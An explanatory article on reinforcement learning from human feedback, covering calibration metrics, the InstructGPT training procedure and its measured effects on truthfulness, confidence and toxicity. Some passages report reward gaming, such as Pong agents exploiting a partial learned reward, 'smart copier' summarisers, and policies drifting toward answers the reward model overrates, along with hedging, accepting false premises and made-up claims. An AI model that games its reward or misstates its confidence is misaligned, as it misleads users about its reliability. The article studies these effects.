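# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: the standard procedure and its effects on calibration, confidence and other model behaviour

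## Language models, alignment training and the meaning of calibration

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people prefer. People compare answers from the model, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) then shifts the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, and Anthropic, Meta and others have used it for their own chatbots.

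RLHF is the best-known form of alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as people want. It also changes properties of the model that the human judges were not asked to assess. One of these is calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, which tends to get worse during alignment training even where accuracy improves. Calibration concerns probabilities, so this section starts with those a language model computes before alignment training.

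### Base models and their probabilities

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A base model has learned only to predict the next token, mostly in text from the web.

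The probability of a whole answer follows from the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt x and an answer y of n tokens,

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

that is, the chance of the first token, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the answer has a probability of 0.68. Long answers get small numbers for this reason alone, so researchers often take the n-th root (here 0.88) before they compare answers of different lengths.

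Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, cite the standard result that the expected value of this loss is lowest if and only if the model's probabilities equal the true ones. Suppose that a certain word follows in some context 70% of the time. A model that gives it a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives it 0.97 has an average loss of 1.07, because its loss is very large when another word follows. Overconfidence therefore raises the average loss on fresh text. But on training data that a network can fit almost perfectly, raising the network's confidence keeps lowering the loss, and Guo and colleagues suspected that this had made the large image classifiers of their day overconfident.

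Whoever runs a model can reshape its distribution with a setting called the temperature, T. The program divides every logit z by T before it converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}.$$

If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature (T) of 1, they have probabilities of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the top token gets nearly all the probability and the model gives the same output each time. The order of the tokens stays the same at every temperature, so a low temperature makes a model look surer of its first choice without changing that choice. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) cites analyses finding that lower temperatures tend to improve the quality of generated text but reduce its diversity.

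### Predicting text and doing what a user asks

A base model answers a question only when an answer is a likely continuation of it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continued with George W. Bush, and then with the governor of Florida, an executive order, an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI that had gone through RLHF and other training after the base stage, replied with Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

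This mismatch can cause worse problems than rambling. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) reported an example from Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI. Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might go on to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was predicting the pattern of a random web page.

Further training on good example answers, by the same next-token prediction, narrows the gap but does not close it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) attributed this to the loss, which treats important errors, such as invented facts, the same as unimportant ones, such as picking the wrong synonym. The loss also pushes the model to put probability on every example, including the poor ones. Writing examples is also expensive, and qualities like tone or creativity have no single correct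 answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

### Where learning from comparisons came from

Training on human judgements predates chatbots, and its modern form was developed on simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and asked which behaviour was better. One neural network learned a reward that accounted for the choices, and another learned to earn that reward. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the tasks' true rewards. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed. A further 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, taught a simulated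 robot to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward formula. The team also found a problem that has recurred with the method ever since. When they gathered comparisons only at the start of training, the learned reward captured only part of the goal. Some Pong players learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to text, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They needed only 5,000 comparisons to change the model's style, such as making its prose more cheerful or more vivid. For summaries they used 60,000 and got what they called "smart copiers", models that mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and the team suspected that some raters checked for it as a shortcut to judging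 accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues then supervised their raters much more closely and collected almost 65,000 comparisons of summaries, most of them of Reddit posts. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned from examples alone. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the procedure to instructions of all kinds. Their raters preferred a small model trained this way to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

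In all of these projects, the feedback consisted of choices between outputs and included no judgment of how sure the model should have been of each one.

### What calibration is, and what counts as confidence

A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence p, a fraction p are right. Of 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Guo and colleagues write the condition as

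$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1],$$

where Ŷ is the model's answer, Y the correct one and P̂ the model's confidence.

Calibration differs from accuracy. A weak model that gets 55% of its answers right, all at a confidence of 0.55, is perfectly calibrated, but a strong model that gets 90% right at a confidence of 0.99 is not. Calibration also differs from discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue for calibration with an example of two models that are both right 90% of the time, one of which is more useful because its confidence indicates which answers are likely to be wrong. Strictly, this is a benefit of discrimination, because a model that is right 90% of the time and reports 0.9 on every question is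 also calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

Researchers can measure a language model's confidence in several ways. One is the answer probability, defined above. On a multiple-choice question, this is usually the probability of the token for the chosen letter. For free text, researchers have to decide which tokens make up the answer and how to allow for length, and these decisions affect the result. They can also ask the model the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer. Another measure is stated confidence, which is what the model writes when asked how sure it is, such as "80%" or "fairly certain". Researchers can also look at behaviour, such as whether the model hedges, expresses doubt or declines to answer.

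Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that these signals are not interchangeable. A model's answer probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is poorly calibrated, or the reverse, so a finding about one signal is weak evidence about another until both have been measured. Most users see only the text, so they depend on stated confidence and behaviour, but much research has relied on answer probabilities, which are available without special prompting. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) therefore scores logits, numerical statements of confidence, verbal statements of confidence and agreement across repeated samples separately.

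### Measuring it

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here |B_m| is the number of answers in bin m and N the total number.

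Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its confidence is 0.9, and it gets 54 right, or 90%. On the other 40 its confidence is 0.6, and it gets 20 right, or 50%. The gap between confidence and accuracy is zero in the first group and 0.1 in the second, so the ECE is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. If the model gave the same answers but with a confidence of 0.97 on every question, its accuracy would still be 74%, but the ECE would rise to 0.97 − 0.74 = 0.23.

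A reliability diagram plots the same information, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal; points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence. The first version of the model has one point on the diagonal, at (0.9, 0.9), and one slightly below it, at (0.6, 0.5). The second version has a single point far below it, at (0.97, 0.74). The diagram does not show how many answers each point represents, which the ECE accounts for with its weights.

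Two further measures catch what the ECE misses. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one carries the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, counting ties as half a win, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

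The table applies all three measures to the same 100 answers, with four different sets of confidences.

| Confidence on the 60 / on the 40 | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 / 0.60 | 74% | 0.04 | 0.158 | 0.75 |
| 0.97 / 0.97 | 74% | 0.23 | 0.245 | 0.50 |
| 0.74 / 0.74 | 74% | 0.00 | 0.192 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 / 0.94 | 74% | 0.23 | 0.236 | 0.75 |

The third row shows why a low ECE proves little by itself. A model that attaches its average accuracy to every answer has an ECE of zero, although its confidence is useless for telling a good answer from a bad one. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the same point about a classifier that ignores its input. The Brier score is less prone to this problem because it is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is lowest when the confidences match the true probabilities. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that it splits into parts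 for calibration, resolution and uncertainty. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy and is 0.192 in every row. Resolution measures how well the confidences sort answers into groups that differ in accuracy, and it is subtracted from the score. The first row has a calibration penalty of 0.004 and a resolution of 0.038, so its Brier score is 0.004 − 0.038 + 0.192 = 0.158. In the third row both terms are zero, so the score is 0.192.

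The second and fourth rows have the same ECE but show different problems. In the fourth row the confidences are far too high but still in the right order, so anyone who had checked the model against known answers could fully correct them by reading 0.99 as 0.9 and 0.94 as 0.5. In the second row the safe answers and the coin-flips all have a confidence of 0.97, so no rescaling can separate them. When a study reports that some kind of training raised a model's ECE, readers also need the AUROC to tell which of the two problems occurred.

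*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE when a model is nearly always right. A model that reports 0.97 confidence on every answer has an ECE of 0.23 on the questions above. On an easier test, where 96% of its answers were right, its ECE would be 0.01. A newer model can therefore have a lower ECE than its predecessor simply because it answers more questions correctly. ECE also depends on the number of bins, which papers rarely justify.

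All of these measures need only a confidence and a right-or-wrong verdict for each answer. Most benchmarks already provide both, but developers seldom publish the results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, and found dozens of capability and safety benchmarks but no calibration figures. They name one exception, OpenAI's older technical report on GPT-4, which described how RLHF had affected the model's calibration.

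## The three-step procedure of Ouyang et al. (2022)

Ouyang and colleagues trained the InstructGPT models from GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI built in 2020, using versions with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Their procedure has three steps, and each later step uses the output of the one before it.

| Step | What goes in | What people do | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | GPT-3 and about 13,000 prompts | Write a good answer to each prompt | A model that imitates those answers |
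| 2. Reward modelling | About 33,000 prompts, each with 4 to 9 answers from models | Rank the answers | A reward model, which gives any answer a score |
| 3. Reinforcement learning | The SFT model, the reward model and about 31,000 prompts | Nothing | InstructGPT |

Steps 2 and 3 can be repeated. People rank answers from the newest model, and a new reward model is trained on those rankings. In practice, most of the rankings were of answers from models that had gone through SFT but not reinforcement learning.

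### The prompts and the people

Most of the prompts came from customers of OpenAI's API, the paid service for querying its models. The team used only API prompts entered in the Playground, a test page where a notice warned users that OpenAI might train on their prompts. They removed prompts that shared a long opening, kept at most 200 per user, filtered personal information out of the training prompts and ensured that no user's prompts appeared in both the training and test data. More than 96% of the text was English.

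Customers seldom sent GPT-3 plain instructions, so Ouyang et al. had few to train on. They had contractors write some and trained a first model on them. In early 2021, they put that model on the Playground and collected the prompts that users submitted.

Customers asked for a piece of writing in 46% of their prompts and for ideas in another 11%. Only about 18% of the prompts involved question answering or classification, the kinds of task researchers usually use to measure calibration.

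OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the human work through the freelance site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. The screening test measured how often candidates agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, with a soft cutoff of 75%. The researchers also graded candidates' own answers to delicate prompts. Of the 19 contractors who later filled in a survey about themselves, about three-quarters were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%).

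Two contractors who compared the same answers agreed on which was better 72.6% of the time. Agreement was 77.3% within a second group, who had taken no screening test and produced no training data. To save money, the team had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so the training data contained little information about whether 55% or 95% of people would have shared a given judgment.

The researchers told contractors to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. Contractors put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because the researchers said these were what they really cared about. Training a model to put harmlessness ahead of the user's request would have meant deciding what it should refuse, and the researchers left that for later.

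Ouyang and colleagues claimed to have shown that a model can learn the preferences of one particular group, and explicitly did not claim that this was the right group. Contractors supplied the judgements, but the researchers wrote the instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers determined what the prompts were about, and for most of the project those customers came from a waiting list that had begun with OpenAI employees. The contractors saw only the prompt, so they had to guess what its author wanted.

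### Step 1: imitating written answers

In the first step, contractors wrote answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to predict those answers token by token, just as it had learned to predict web text. The training set had 12,725 prompts, of which contractors had written 11,295. The data was less varied than that number suggests, because the team often made several training examples from one instruction by swapping the worked examples attached to it. The answers were short, averaging 38 tokens for the contractors' own prompts and 88 for the customers' prompts.

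The team trained the SFT models for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. After the first pass, the models' loss on answers held back from training was getting worse, a sign of overfitting. But further passes kept improving both the reward model's scores and people's ratings, so the team chose its final SFT models by reward score rather than by this loss.

This choice matters for calibration. The rising held-out loss means that the models' probabilities were becoming worse predictions of what a contractor would write, even though people preferred the answers. Ouyang and colleagues did not investigate what kind of error the models were making, but it was likely overconfidence, for the same reason that Guo and colleagues suspected in image classifiers that fitted their training data almost perfectly.

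Most of the paper's comparisons use the 16-epoch models as the SFT baseline, but reinforcement learning started from separate SFT models. These were trained for two epochs on the answers, with 10% of the training mix made up of text of the kind used to pretrain GPT-3. Differences between the paper's "SFT" and "PPO" results therefore don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

### Step 2: turning rankings into a reward

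The reward model is a language model with a new last layer, which computes a single number for a prompt and a complete answer instead of a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The team used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size (a policy is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over answers). A 175-billion-parameter version could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable and it would have required far more compute in step 3.

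A contractor saw between four and nine answers to a prompt and ranked them. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. For each prompt, the reward model learns by minimising

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma(r_w - r_l).$$

Here r_w is the score that the reward model, with parameters θ, gives to the answer the contractor preferred (y_w), and r_l is the score of the one they ranked lower (y_l). The sum covers every pair in the ranking, and the fraction in front turns it into an average. The function σ turns any number into a probability. Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

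$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma(r_w - r_l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}.$$

Suppose the reward model scores one answer at 1.5 and another at 0.5. With this gap of 1, it predicts that a contractor will prefer the higher-scoring answer with a probability of 0.73. The probability is 0.5 for equal scores, 0.88 for a gap of 2 and 0.95 for a gap of 3. For a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the contractor picks the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if the contractor picks the other. In the second case, training pushes the two scores together or reverses their order.

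The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change the result. To set a zero point, the team shifted the scores so that the contractors' own written answers averaged 0.

The 36 comparisons from one ranking of nine answers overlap, since each answer appears in eight of them. When the team shuffled all comparisons into one dataset, the same answer could contribute to eight separate updates, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. They fixed this by treating all the comparisons from one prompt as a single batch element, so that they contribute to one update together. This also takes much less computation, because the reward model scores each of the nine answers only once, and those scores are used for all 36 comparisons. With 64 prompts to a batch, one update could draw on as many as 2,304 comparisons.

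The team encouraged contractors to mark ties in the interface when answers were of similar quality, but dropped the ties before training. Dropping them makes people's preferences look stronger than they are. Suppose 45 of 100 people prefer answer A, 15 prefer B and 40 see no difference. Without the ties, A wins 75% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.1. If each tie counted as half a win for both answers, A would win 65% of the time, and the gap would be 0.6.

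To check that the reward model had learned more than the quirks of particular contractors, Ouyang et al. split the contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 72.4% on contractors in the training groups to 69.6% on those in the group left out. Both figures are close to the 73% rate at which contractors agreed with each other, but a reward model could in principle exceed that rate. If 84% of contractors preferred the same response in every comparison, two contractors picked at random would agree 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), while a model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right 84% of the time.

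The reward used in the next step is therefore a moderately accurate prediction of what a contractor would choose. An error that contractors tend to miss does not lower an answer's score, though the team did tell contractors to skip tasks they lacked the expertise for.

### Step 3: training against the reward

The last step uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI researchers had published in 2017. Each episode is a game with one move, in which the policy receives a prompt, writes an answer and gets a score. The team ran 256,000 episodes on its 31,000 prompts, so each prompt came up about eight times. One round of training goes like this:

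1. The program draws 512 prompts, and the policy writes an answer to each at a temperature of 1.
2. The reward model scores every answer. The program also deducts a penalty for each token, explained below.
3. A value function, which is another network of 6 billion parameters and starts as a copy of the reward model, estimates how much reward to expect at each point in the answer. The difference between the reward that arrived and the reward expected is called the advantage.
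4. The program raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. PPO limits the size of each change. Once a token's probability has moved about 20% from its value at the time of writing, pushing it further in the same direction brings no more gain.

Over all rounds, the training maximises this objective:

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\phi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\bigl[\log \pi_\phi(z)\bigr].$$

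The policy π_φ has parameters φ, which are all that changes. The reward model and the SFT model stay fixed.

The term r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, averaged over prompts and the policy's own answers. Training on this term alone would push the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest, including answers it scores too highly by mistake. Such answers become more likely as the policy moves away from the SFT models, because the reward model was trained mostly on those models' answers.

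The term with β is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It compares the probability the policy gives to its answer with the probability the SFT model gives to the same answer. The logarithm is 0 when the two are equal, so there is no penalty, and 4.6 when the policy makes the answer 100 times more likely than the SFT model does.

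With β at 0.02, the value the team used, the penalty for that hundredfold increase is only 0.09 points of reward. A penalty of one full point corresponds to a logarithm of 50, which means making an answer about 5 × 10²¹ times more likely. For an answer of 50 tokens, this amounts to multiplying each token's probability by 2.7. One point of reward is also the difference between an even split of contractors and 73% in favour. The penalty thus allows the policy to concentrate heavily on answers that people would only moderately prefer. (Without its last term, the objective has an exact solution, in which β controls how strong this concentration is.) The team chose the value by trying a range and asking people to rate the answers, not for its effect on probabilities. The answers were poor at 0, where there is no penalty, and also at 2. The best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

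The term with γ rewards the policy for still predicting passages from GPT-3's training data well, as the base model was trained to do. Here z stands for one such passage. Ouyang and colleagues set γ to 27.8 and used eight passages for every episode, which doubled the training time. The size of γ is not comparable with that of the 0.02 coefficient, because the two multiply different quantities. The team called models with this term PPO-ptx and models without it, where γ is 0, PPO. The name InstructGPT normally refers to PPO-ptx.

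These steps took much less compute than training the base model. Training the 175-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model took 60 petaflop/s-days and the SFT baseline took 4.9, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for one day. *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, OpenAI's January 2022 announcement of the models, suggested that the procedure "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because so little extra training could hardly have taught it many new ones.

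The models on OpenAI's API did not always match those in the paper. OpenAI said in a footnote that it had trained the API versions with the same human data but a slightly different method. According to *Update to mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the company later explained that it had trained text-davinci-002, a well-known API model, using only supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model answers that people had rated 7 out of 7. OpenAI trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with PPO. Experiments on text-davinci-002 are therefore not evidence about reinforcement learning, though people thought they were at the time.

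### What people preferred

The team mainly tested the models on prompts from customers whose text it had not used in training. Contractors compared each model's answers with those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. By this measure, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did better than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85 ± 3% of the time.

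Part of that gap came from how GPT-3 was prompted. When GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt with examples of instructions and answers, InstructGPT's share of wins against it fell to 71%. The order from worst to best was GPT-3, GPT-3 with this prompt, SFT, and the models trained with PPO. The pretraining term made little difference to what people preferred.

Judges also preferred InstructGPT on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The team added this test because the original prompts came from people writing for early InstructGPT models, which puts GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The second group of contractors, who had contributed no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first, which suggests that the result was not due only to judges favouring models trained on their own tastes.

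Ouyang et al. also compared InstructGPT with two versions of GPT-3, one fine-tuned on about a million examples from FLAN and the other on about a million from T0. Both are large collections of standard language tasks rewritten as instructions. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Ouyang et al. think this is partly because most tasks in such collections are ones a program can grade, whereas most customers wanted open-ended writing.

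### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

On "closed-domain" tasks, where the answer should stick to a given text, as a summary should, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers, against 41% for GPT-3. This headline comparison leaves out the SFT baseline. In figures that OpenAI published with its announcement, averaged over model sizes, the rate was 41% for GPT-3, 8% for SFT and 17% for InstructGPT. The models with reinforcement learning therefore made things up about twice as often as those trained only on demonstrations.

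OpenAI did not explain this result. Answer length may be part of the reason, since the SFT models had learned from very short answers, which leave less room for made-up facts. Lin, Gao and colleagues later found that the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning often leads language models to make more false claims, and that both stages contribute.

On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the pattern is reversed, and the improvement appears only with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's scores, again averaged over model sizes, were 0.22 for GPT-3, 0.21 for SFT and 0.41 for InstructGPT. The real improvement is probably smaller. The team thanked two of the benchmark's creators for pointing out that its automatic scoring exaggerated the gains of the PPO models. Human graders found small but significant improvements, though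 the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The paper first described InstructGPT as truthful and informative "about twice as often" as GPT-3, but Ouyang and colleagues changed this to "more often" in the NeurIPS version.

One variant of the test comes close to measuring confidence. Its prompt included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless the model was completely certain. With this prompt, the large PPO model gave true answers 94% of the time by the automatic scoring, but answers that were both true and informative only 59% of the time. The figures were 61% and 32% for PPO-ptx, and 44% and 24% for GPT-3. The two PPO models evidently gave non-committal replies more readily than GPT-3. Calibration depends on whether they gave these replies to the questions they would otherwise have got wrong, and the paper has no figures on that.

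InstructGPT's toxicity relative to GPT-3 depended on the prompt. When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic continuations. Without that instruction the difference disappeared, and when the prompt asked for biased and offensive language, InstructGPT was considerably more toxic. It was better than GPT-3 at following both kinds of instruction. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs.

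### The alignment tax

The training made the models worse at some tasks that customers had not asked for. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax, and worried that developers will be tempted to skip training models to behave well if it makes them less capable. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models on four public benchmarks, with a few worked examples in each prompt. Higher scores are better.

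| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with some arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

PPO without the pretraining term scored lower than GPT-3 on all four benchmarks. Adding the term recovered most of the loss, and on HellaSwag the result exceeded GPT-3's. The term helped less when the prompt contained no worked examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, SFT 15.8, PPO 13.1 and PPO-ptx 15.2, so most of the loss was already present in the SFT model and the pretraining term recovered little of it.

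The team also tried a seemingly simpler way to keep the policy near its starting point, a stronger KL penalty, on the smallest model with GPT-3 itself as the reference. Even at a β of 2, a hundred times the normal value, the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP remained, and the reward fell sharply. Staying close to the old model on customers' prompts evidently does not preserve its abilities on other kinds of text, so the policy had to keep training on such text.

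### Hedging in words, certainty in probabilities

Among the "simple mistakes" that the team noticed in InstructGPT was a tendency to hedge. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the large model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. It listed the size, weight and density of the ball, the material of the pumpkin and other factors, and then offered several outcomes, the last of which was that the ball might completely obliterate the pumpkin. As the researchers noted, the pumpkin would very likely explode. (GPT-3's answer was that a pumpkin is a strong magnet.)

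The team suspected that the hedging came from its own instructions, which told contractors to reward epistemic humility (admitting what one doesn't know). Contractors may therefore have favoured answers that hedged. If the reward model learned from this that cautious phrases raise an answer's score in general, PPO would add them to answers to easy questions as well as hard ones. Users could not then judge from the hedging whether an answer was likely to be right. This explanation is plausible but untested. The team chose the pumpkin prompt to illustrate the problem and did not count how often it happened. They expected that people could largely fix it by finding prompts that provoke it and adding those to the training data.

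InstructGPT could also accept a false premise. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it answered with invented claims about what "some experts believe", then cautioned that no hard scientific evidence supported any of them.

While the text became more hesitant, the probabilities on one kind of test moved towards greater certainty. The bias tests consist of pairs of sentences that differ in a detail such as a pronoun: a mechanic calls to say that "he", or that "she", has finished the repair. The team computed the probability of each sentence, scaled the two so that they added up to one, and took the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 when the split is even and 0 when one sentence gets everything. An unbiased model should have no preference and an entropy of 1. These are the averages for the largest models:

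| Test and instruction | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogender, no instruction | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Winogender, told to be respectful | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| CrowS-Pairs, no instruction | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| CrowS-Pairs, told to be respectful | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

An entropy of 0.41 corresponds to a split of about 92 to 8, and 0.24 to about 96 to 4. Ouyang and colleagues saw no clear pattern in which sentence the models favoured. They thought the instructed models were more certain of their outputs, whether or not those outputs were stereotyped.

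The SFT model has the lowest entropy in every row, so imitating written answers was enough to sharpen the probabilities without any reward. The higher entropy after PPO may not mean that PPO restored some uncertainty, because the SFT baseline was trained for 16 passes over the answers and the models used to start PPO were trained for only two. The pretraining term appears to raise entropy. PPO-ptx has about the same entropy as GPT-3 when the prompt contains no instruction, but its entropy drops when the prompt includes an instruction to be respectful, most clearly on CrowS-Pairs.

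None of this measures calibration. The sentence pairs have no right answer, so there is no accuracy to compare with the model's confidence.

### Why the team measured truthfulness

Ouyang et al. wanted their models to be honest as well as helpful and harmless. They thought testing honesty would require comparing a model's statements with its "belief" about the correct answer, which they could not infer because the model was a large black box. They instead measured truthfulness, meaning whether the statements are true, by how often the models made up information and how they performed on TruthfulQA. They conceded that this captured only a small part of what people mean by truthfulness.

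Calibration would have been easier to test. On multiple-choice benchmarks such as HellaSwag, the team already chose the model's answer by comparing the options' average log probability per token, and it knew which option was correct. It could have converted these log probabilities into confidences and compared them with accuracy without any more human labour, but the paper reports only accuracy.

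## How the procedure became a default and what has been added since

For a few years after 2022, the three-step procedure described by Ouyang and colleagues was the standard way to turn a base model into a chatbot. Developers have since changed who judges the answers, which algorithm uses the judgments and how much of the training depends on them. Papers published in 2026 still call RLHF the dominant method, but some developers now train leading models without a reward model of the kind InstructGPT used. Whether RLHF is still the standard depends on how broadly the term is defined and where each method gets its training signal.

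### From ChatGPT to Llama 3

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 but never published the full training procedure. Lambert writes in *Lecture 1* of a course on RLHF that the company hinted that it had used the same three steps. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 also named RLHF as a training stage but gave few details.

Other laboratories were already doing similar work. DeepMind's Sparrow (2022) combined RLHF with explicit rules for dialogue. Anthropic used RLHF in 2022 to train an assistant to be helpful and harmless, and released the human comparisons as a dataset, HH-RLHF. Researchers outside the company have used the dataset widely, including in a recipe from September 2026.

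People compared the answers in all of these projects. In the original version of Constitutional AI, also from 2022, Anthropic used a model to judge harmlessness, while people still judged helpfulness. A model first writes an answer, criticises it against a list of written principles and revises it, and the developers fine-tune the model on the revised answers. A model then compares pairs of new answers by the same principles, and the developers train the reward model on its choices. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) quotes one instruction, which is to choose the response "least likely to be viewed as harmful or offensive to a non-western audience".

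Researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback. It needs less human labour, but Guruprakash and Krithika (2026), in *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, point out that the result depends on the quality of the principles. The rest of the procedure stays the same, so its effects on a model's probabilities should also occur with AI feedback. The practice has spread well beyond Anthropic. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, says that much of the feedback in "RLHF" now comes from AI.

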